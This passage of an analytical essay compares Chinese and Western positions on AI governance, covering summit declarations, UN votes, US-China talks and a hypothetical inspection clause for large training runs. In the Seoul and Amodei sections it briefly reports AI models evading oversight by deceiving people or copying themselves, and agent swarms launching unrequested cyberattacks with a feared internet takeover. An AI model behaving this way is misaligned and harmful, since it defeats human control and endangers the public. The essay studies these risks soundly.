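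The official phrase therefore fails the second of the three tests for a thin claim, because governments that reject the doctrine won't sign the words. Governments readily accept the idea that humanity shares a future when someone other than China expresses it, so the refusals reflect China's reputation as well as the phrase. Indian officials draw their version from a religious and literary tradition, yet no one refused it on the grounds that signing would endorse Hinduism.

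### What governments have signed about AI

The main international texts on AI omit the official phrase, but they differ in what they say about danger and in how much of China's other language they include.

| Text | Who accepted it | What it says about danger | What it shares with China's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible | Help for developing countries; room for national differences in classifying risks |
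| US-led General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All members by consensus; 123 co-sponsors, including China | Accidents, malicious use, threats to human rights | Closing the gap between countries with AI and those without |
| China-led General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | All members by consensus; more than 140 co-sponsors | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | Capacity-building; a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
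| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing specific |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | Closing digital divides; avoiding concentrated markets |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | At least 86 countries, including China and the United States | Secure and robust AI is a basis for trust | Sharing the benefits; respect for national sovereignty |

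The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to the Western warnings. It mentions catastrophic harm and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but not extinction. Catastrophe from a loss of control is still close enough to the danger in those warnings to show that China's government is willing to sign a text about it with the United States.

Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister of science and technology, told the Bletchley summit that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier, made the same claim. China signed the Bletchley Declaration even though it does not include this right and has only a sentence about helping developing countries.

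China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. The ministers were more specific than the drafters at Bletchley, describing severe risks from models that evade human oversight, including by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Chinese scientists had signed red lines against the same behaviour in Beijing two months before. The government may have been reluctant to go as far as its scientists, or it may not have wanted to be associated with the other signatories, since a smaller group of leaders without China had just issued a declaration in Seoul that invoked democratic values. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines did sign the ministers' statement, which suggests that concern about severe risks is not limited to rich countries.

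In 2024, China co-sponsored the American resolution on AI in the General Assembly, and the United States supported the Chinese one after negotiating changes to it, though the two are often seen as rivals. The American resolution says that governments must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, while the Chinese one is mostly about training, infrastructure and access. Neither covers military AI.

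The United States also accepted a softened version of one of China's complaints. The Global AI Governance Initiative opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The July resolution instead calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Both governments accepted this wording, but they could still disagree about whether American controls on chip exports, which stayed in place, discriminated unfairly.

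The statement by Biden and Xi in Lima is the clearest case of a thin claim, one that doesn't depend on any view of development or sovereignty. Both governments published it, and it covers only the principle that a human being must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi could agree to this without accepting wider commitments on military AI. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a longer document on that subject, which about 60 countries accepted at another summit in Seoul.

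The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, but not because of anything Chinese in the text. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, though he also warned against buying technology from authoritarian governments. Britain refused partly because the statement was too weak on danger. A British spokesman said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

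The United States and Britain returned to sign the New Delhi Declaration. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organizations signed it. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts all 88 as countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organizations. The Declaration calls secure AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", a reason that is not specific to AI and would also apply to technologies such as online banking. China endorsed the text, although TIME reported that the country was "all but absent" from the summit.

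The Declaration has its own guiding principle, which ThePrint (2026) gives as "Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya", Sanskrit for "welfare for all, happiness for all". A draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) opens with this principle and then says that AI's promise depends on humanity sharing its benefits, an argument Chinese officials also make. Apparently a host can include a local moral tradition in an AI declaration without driving anyone away, as long as signing doesn't seem to endorse the host's plans for the world.

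The warnings in the summit declarations got weaker between Bletchley and New Delhi as the number of signatures grew. This may reflect the hosts' different aims rather than a lack of interest in survival among most governments. Britain wanted a meeting about safety, France wanted investment and India wanted development. No host has yet asked 86 countries to sign Bletchley's sentence about catastrophe, so nobody knows how many would refuse.

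### The UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting on AI governance, the Global Dialogue. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes their purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides. China gives a similar account of what AI governance is for.

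When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

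UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States objected to the panel's mandate as an overreach. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This is an appeal to sovereignty, since the United States doesn't want foreigners to decide what American laboratories may do. In this respect its position is close to the Chinese Communist Party's doctrine of non-interference.

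The panel's first report contains a warning that might belong in a survival text. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel found AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel also argued that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. One of its two chairs is Yoshua Bengio, who helped start the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared that doing so would politicize the evidence. Governments could therefore support the panel without committing to act on its findings.

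The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The organizers held six months of consultations beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and campaigners, put safety first.

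This split doesn't fit either side's preferred account. Governments in general share China's emphasis on development. But if official texts are mainly about capacity-building, that may reflect what governments want for themselves more than what their people fear. China's argument that every *state* should have an equal voice would give governments' ranking more weight than everyone else's.

At the session in Geneva, China's ambassador spoke about the AI gap between countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). The European Commission's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. An American adviser talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

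### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The Chinese and American governments published different versions of the AI agreement they reached during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The White House statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese one, announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the American title doesn't mean that the two governments agreed to discuss machines more intelligent than people.

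The two versions match except for the names and one preposition (the next exchange would take place "in" November in the Chinese version and "by" November in the American one). Neither version of the AI item mentions a shared future, sovereignty or equal rights to develop AI. The two governments avoided a dispute over vocabulary by each publishing its own text. They have done something like this since 1972, when Nixon and Zhou Enlai set out their disagreements in separate paragraphs of one communiqué. If the parties to a future AI treaty disagreed over the official phrase, each side could sign a common list of obligations and attach its own preamble.

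The two leaders gave different reasons for talking. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. According to China's account of the talks, reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. In 2023, warnings that AI could threaten human survival came mostly from the West, and a sceptic might have asked whether China's concern was sincere. By September 2026, Xi was calling for human control while Trump doubted the danger.

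ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement contained few details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account of the American aims before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Officials can defend both of these practical measures at home for their own reasons.

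After Shenzhen, Bessent announced a bigger agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the two leaders agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then describes the agreement as covering "major" military operations. Under that second description, a drone might be allowed to attack a single truck without human involvement, which the first would forbid.

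China's account doesn't confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says only that Xi asked the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and doesn't mention military decisions. Perhaps Xi agreed privately and Chinese officials preferred not to publish it, or perhaps Bessent mistook a general remark about human control for a promise about military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The Lima statement of 2024 is better evidence of what both governments accept, because both put it in writing.

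EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the Shenzhen meetings to oppose global regulation of AI. The leaders left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The agreement is roughly the separate area of cooperation that the scientists in Venice had recommended, though it is small so far.

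### What developing countries have said

The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, usually speaks at the UN together with China. Uruguay's representative spoke for both before the vote on the scientific panel. According to the United Nations, she asked for international rules that give developing countries a fair say in how the world governs AI, and said AI could improve public services, education and health. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the group also asks that experts be chosen transparently and on merit, with regional diversity.

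This is China's argument from fairness, made by others. They want a seat at the table and a share of the benefits, and a government can agree without taking a position on American alliances or one-party rule. South Centre, a research organization that developing countries run together, was blunter in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), telling the Geneva meeting that it wanted implementation "backed by financing & measurable progress". A government that wants these things won't be satisfied for long by a slogan about shared destiny.

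Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains why some governments are receptive to these demands. Chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel put the US share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 percent and China's at roughly 15 percent. By that measure, China is one of the countries rich in computing power, though it speaks alongside countries that have little.

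Co-sponsoring a Chinese resolution is weak evidence of agreement with Chinese doctrine. The UN has 193 members. If 123 of them co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024, which was about human rights, and more than 140 co-sponsored the Chinese one that July, which was about capacity-building, at least 70 must have sponsored both. Those governments can't have been choosing between two world orders, since sponsoring a General Assembly resolution requires nothing of a government and may please another that builds roads or sells chips.

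Kazakhstan, for example, has good reason to be on friendly terms with both of its potential suppliers, the United States and China. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, according to Tanner and colleagues. In July its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, as Jiemian reported.

Some participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize dismissed the launch of WAICO as "optics". They said it had few African participants, but SESEC later counted 13 African signatories. They argued more convincingly that Chinese companies have done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats have by making commitments. If so, a health ministry can get most of what it wants from China by downloading open models, without taking a position on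 Chinese doctrine.

But aid and access don't explain all of the support. Some governments favour non-interference because they also jail their critics and don't want to be criticised for it in Geneva. They don't need Chinese money to vote for a resolution that replaces criticism with cooperation. Their support for the doctrine's sovereignty clauses is sincere, even if they have never thought about the community with a shared future. Others have a more honourable reason to distrust outside interference, which is that they remember colonial rule. A count of 28 or 140 supporters includes both groups, and the votes don't show which governments belong to which.

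### How the record fits the rival readings

The Bletchley Declaration and the Lima statement fit the view that Chinese and Western warnings refer to the same interest, which predicts that the two governments will agree on danger once the doctrine is removed. Seoul is harder to explain on that view, because the text described the danger in more detail and China did not join. Trump's position is also hard to explain, because he accepted a dialogue on AI risks while denying the risk that the scientists care about most. Two governments can agree on a sentence about human control even if only one of them, or neither, fears losing it.

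The order-building reading, that China mainly wants to write the doctrine into the world's rules, fits what happened at the Human Rights Council. Chinese diplomats got the phrase into a text when they needed only a majority, and the text moved attention from criticizing governments to cooperating with them. The reading fits AI less well. If it were right, Chinese negotiators should have held out for the doctrine at Bletchley, when the British government badly wanted a Chinese signature, but they seem to have settled for taking part.

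If the phrase is an empty label, it is easy to explain why China accepted a British declaration without it. But it is then hard to explain why China would threaten to veto a resolution about Afghanistan over a reference to the Belt and Road. Chinese diplomats may have been showing loyalty, since their superiors in Beijing would notice if Xi's favourite project disappeared from a text that used to mention it, but not if it was missing from a British declaration that never had.

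The order-builders can also reply that neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Lima statement gives anyone a right to check what a Chinese laboratory is doing, so China didn't need a non-interference clause and gave up nothing by signing without one.

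## Whether sovereignty and development give way when survival is at stake

A government can promise to keep AI under human control without letting anyone check whether it does. Suppose negotiators proposed a treaty with this clause:

> No party may train an AI system with more than 10²⁷ operations, or let a company do so, unless international inspectors have access to the data centre.

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The number of operations used in training roughly indicates how capable a system will be, and the European Union already presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks. Under the clause, each government would declare its large data centres. Inspectors would count the chips, check the electricity use and compare the machines' records with the company's declaration. Leicht and Singer (2026),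 in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that verification science is still young and that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

The clause is minimal and doesn't mention a shared future, democracy or alliances. But a government that signs it must either let foreigners into its most secret data centers, which means giving up some sovereignty, or stop its companies at the limit, which means giving up some development. If it puts human survival first and believes the danger is serious, it should be willing to accept one of these losses.

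In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI says Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", which regulators can manage. An official with that view could reject the clause without ranking sovereignty above survival, because they wouldn't believe survival was at stake.

### Sovereignty and foreign inspectors

Chinese officials could accept the clause without giving up the principle of sovereignty. Non-interference protects a state from outsiders who act without its consent, and a state that signs a treaty has consented. In 1923 Germany argued that a treaty on the Kiel Canal limited its sovereignty, and international judges ruled that the right to make binding agreements is part of sovereignty. Chinese negotiators would probably still want the clause changed so that inspectors visit American laboratories on the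 same terms and China has a say in who the inspectors are.

China accepted a similar bargain in 1997, when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons and opens military sites and ordinary chemical factories to international inspectors. China declared facilities where it had once made such weapons, and inspectors have since visited the country hundreds of times. Any member may also demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The accused government can't refuse, though it can conceal equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty organization's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

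China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it had a good excuse to stay out. In the summer of 1993, a few months after China signed the Convention, American officials accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, but the United States refused to apologize.

China has been much less willing to accept inspection aimed at it alone. In July 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a second study of the origins of Covid-19, including audits of laboratories in the area of the first known cases. A Chinese vice minister of health rejected the plan and accused its drafters of arrogance towards science. The audits might have helped prevent another pandemic, which would endanger everyone. But they would have covered laboratories in Wuhan and none in America, and they implied an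 accusation against China. The AI clause has neither fault, so the Convention is probably the better guide to how China would respond.

Even so, the Convention required China to give up less than the AI clause would. A country with nuclear weapons has little use for nerve gas, while Chinese leaders expect AI to strengthen both the economy and the army. China also gained from the Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. An AI inspector who learned how a company trained its best model could also take that knowledge home. No member of the Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether China or any other great power would allow one.

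### Development and security

Equal development is a harder obstacle than sovereignty. Xi said when he set out the holistic national security concept that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development. Officials call this "coordinating development and security". Each depends on the other and neither comes first, so an official can't use the formula to decide what to do when a safety rule would stop a promising model.

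The Chinese saying that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity is a reason to put development first. The State Council Information Office used nearly the same words about trade in 2023. There is a serious argument for the saying. In the nineteenth century, countries with better ships and guns forced the Qing empire to open its ports, and Chinese officials often say that backward countries get beaten. A government with that history may regard falling behind in AI as a threat to the nation's survival. The saying depends on development making people safer, however, and the clause is for cases in which development might be the danger.

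The party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan, which its leaders adopted in October 2025, make coordinating development and security one of the plan's principles. The provisions on AI are mostly about growth. They call for an "AI Plus" programme to spread the technology through industry, culture, welfare and government, and for China to take the lead in its industrial use. The recommendations also call for better laws and ethical guidelines on AI, and list it among the new fields in which the state should strengthen national security. They do not specify a level of danger at which companies should stop. The State Council's August 2025 plan for AI Plus sets a numerical target for spreading AI, under which new smart devices and AI agents should reach more than 90 percent of their potential use by 2030.

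Yet the party has previously put development second. In the spring of 2022 the authorities locked down Shanghai for about two months to stop Covid-19, under the slogan "people first, life first". China's economy grew by 3 percent that year, against a target of about 5.5 percent. Chinese leaders might well restrict AI just as firmly if they saw it killing people. But the lockdowns came after the virus had killed people, while a limit on AI has to begin before the disaster. Officials could also enforce the lockdowns without other countries' cooperation.

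The clause applies equally to every country, as the Initiative's development clauses would require, but a country that admits inspectors can use its permission to train above the limit only if it has enough chips. American export controls keep many of the best chips from Chinese companies, so Chinese negotiators would probably ask for a second sentence allowing any country that admits inspectors to buy the chips it needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar promise by its members not to restrict trade with each other in chemicals for peaceful purposes.

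In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China won't accept a deal to slow AI if that would leave it in second place permanently. They think the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a deal that both sides can accept.

The history of nuclear testing supports their view of what China will refuse. In 1963 Chinese leaders denounced the treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test as a fraud meant to protect the existing powers' monopoly. China exploded its first bomb the following year. It signed a complete ban in 1996, two months after the last of its 45 tests, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China accepted the limit once it no longer needed the tests to catch up. The United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 tests by then, also waited until a ban would do it little harm.

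### The clause in a world with no outside

Zhao Tingyang would accept the inspectors, since nobody is a foreigner in a tianxia system. His concept of relational rationality, which puts safety from one another before gain, also supports the limit. He would find it harder to accept one of the treaty's closing provisions.

Arms treaties generally let a member leave if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. If an AI treaty had the same rule, a government could give notice, wait 90 days and then train a forbidden system. The other members would have a warning but no way to stop it, so each government's judgement of its own interests would still take priority over everyone's survival. A government could not leave in this way in Zhao's world, because that world would have no outside.

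But neither China nor the United States would be likely to sign without an exit. Governments would also have to appoint the inspectors until Zhao's world institution exists, and the clause would then be the kind of bargain between states that he criticizes at the United Nations.

### Chinese replies to the calls for a slowdown

In an open letter in July 2026, employees of American AI companies asked for something close to the clause. They called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Leicht and Singer put the number of signatures at nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The employees wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down and prove that they had, but didn't yet ask anyone to do so.

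On 12 September, Dario Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
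2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but that Americans and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

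Chinese officials responded mainly to the second half. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt its governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the Americans wanted "technological hegemony". That reading treated a company director's essay as American policy, although President Trump had played down the idea of a slowdown the day before.

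Scholars and analysts made more specific objections in the state newspaper *Global Times*. Technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Global Times' own investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), reports that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts go further and argue that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China.

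However, some of these critics accepted Amodei's premise. The experts in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, warned that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks. This is the simplest form of the argument for a community with a shared future, and Amodei could agree with it.

The replies to Amodei are therefore poor evidence that China puts development before survival. Two rivals in a dangerous race might agree to slow down, but the one behind would hesitate if the leader also asked it to give up something it needs to compete. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that China worries others may use "security" to restrict its technological development.

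Gao Wen's objection is broader. Gao directs a national laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He opposed "restrictions that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another", and instead wanted rules that would make AI systems trustworthy. He would probably dislike the clause even if American laboratories obeyed it too. But he is only an adviser, and he may think the danger is small.

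The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, thinks AI is dangerous. In September he published a list of six major risks, described in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The first is the threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" from hostile forces that use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. Chen also named two American models as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. His ministry hunts foreign spies, so it would have to be persuaded to let inspectors into the country's best data centres, and a warning about human extinction might not be enough.

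Leicht and Singer expect that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Officials would then find it harder to dismiss the danger as an American pretext.

### The same test for the United States

American policy already applies half of the clause, but only to China. The United States limits how much computing power Chinese companies can get and lets no foreign inspectors into its own laboratories. Chinese companies had been getting around the limits by renting American chips in overseas data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained a rule that closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases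 to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. The treaty clause depends on the same idea, so a Chinese official could suspect that it was another export control that also required inspections.

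Washington has also accused Chinese companies of *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September three American security agencies described "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. Castillo and Chan report that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use the method, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. One safety argument against distillation is that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation also exposes a gap in the clause, because a company could stay under 10²⁷ operations and still learn a great deal from a model that someone else had trained above the limit.

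Chinese officials read the chip controls and the accusations together. Americans tell them that AI will decide the future and that China may not buy the best chips for it, so these officials can easily conclude that the Americans don't intend to share that future. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while keeping it from the best chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

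American officials have usually defended the export controls as a way to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, added the broader aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Tarun Chhabra, who worked for Biden and then for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules.

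A lead can also help with safety, because if American laboratories are a year ahead, they can spend six months making a system safe without falling behind. But they would have to give up part of their lead to do this, and the government has shown little wish to make them. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Qi quotes reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought it important to stay ahead.

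Trump doubts that AI threatens humanity, so his refusal to slow down doesn't show what he would do if he believed it did. Many Americans are more worried than he is. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

American lawmakers have also protected sovereignty against inspectors. When Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for testing. If Congress attached the same exception to the AI clause, the president could keep inspectors out of the laboratories that mattered most, and China would have good reason to demand the same right.

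Amodei is a better test than Trump because he believes the danger is close. He is willing to give up some secrecy and speed. He has let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and in November he announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But he wants to slow down without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He would probably accept the clause if the chip controls stayed in place.

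He fears two disasters, an AI system that nobody controls and a dictatorship that controls one, and he won't reduce the first risk by raising the second. This doesn't mean he cares more about beating China than about survival. Chinese officials can reason the same way, with American domination as the second disaster. Each side can then sincerely put survival first and still refuse the other's terms, because each sees its own defeat as close to destruction.

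The treaty's second sentence would let a country that admits inspectors buy chips. This would be hard for both governments, because Chinese leaders would have to let foreigners into their best laboratories and American leaders would have to let China catch up while the inspectors watched. Neither government has publicly offered this exchange.
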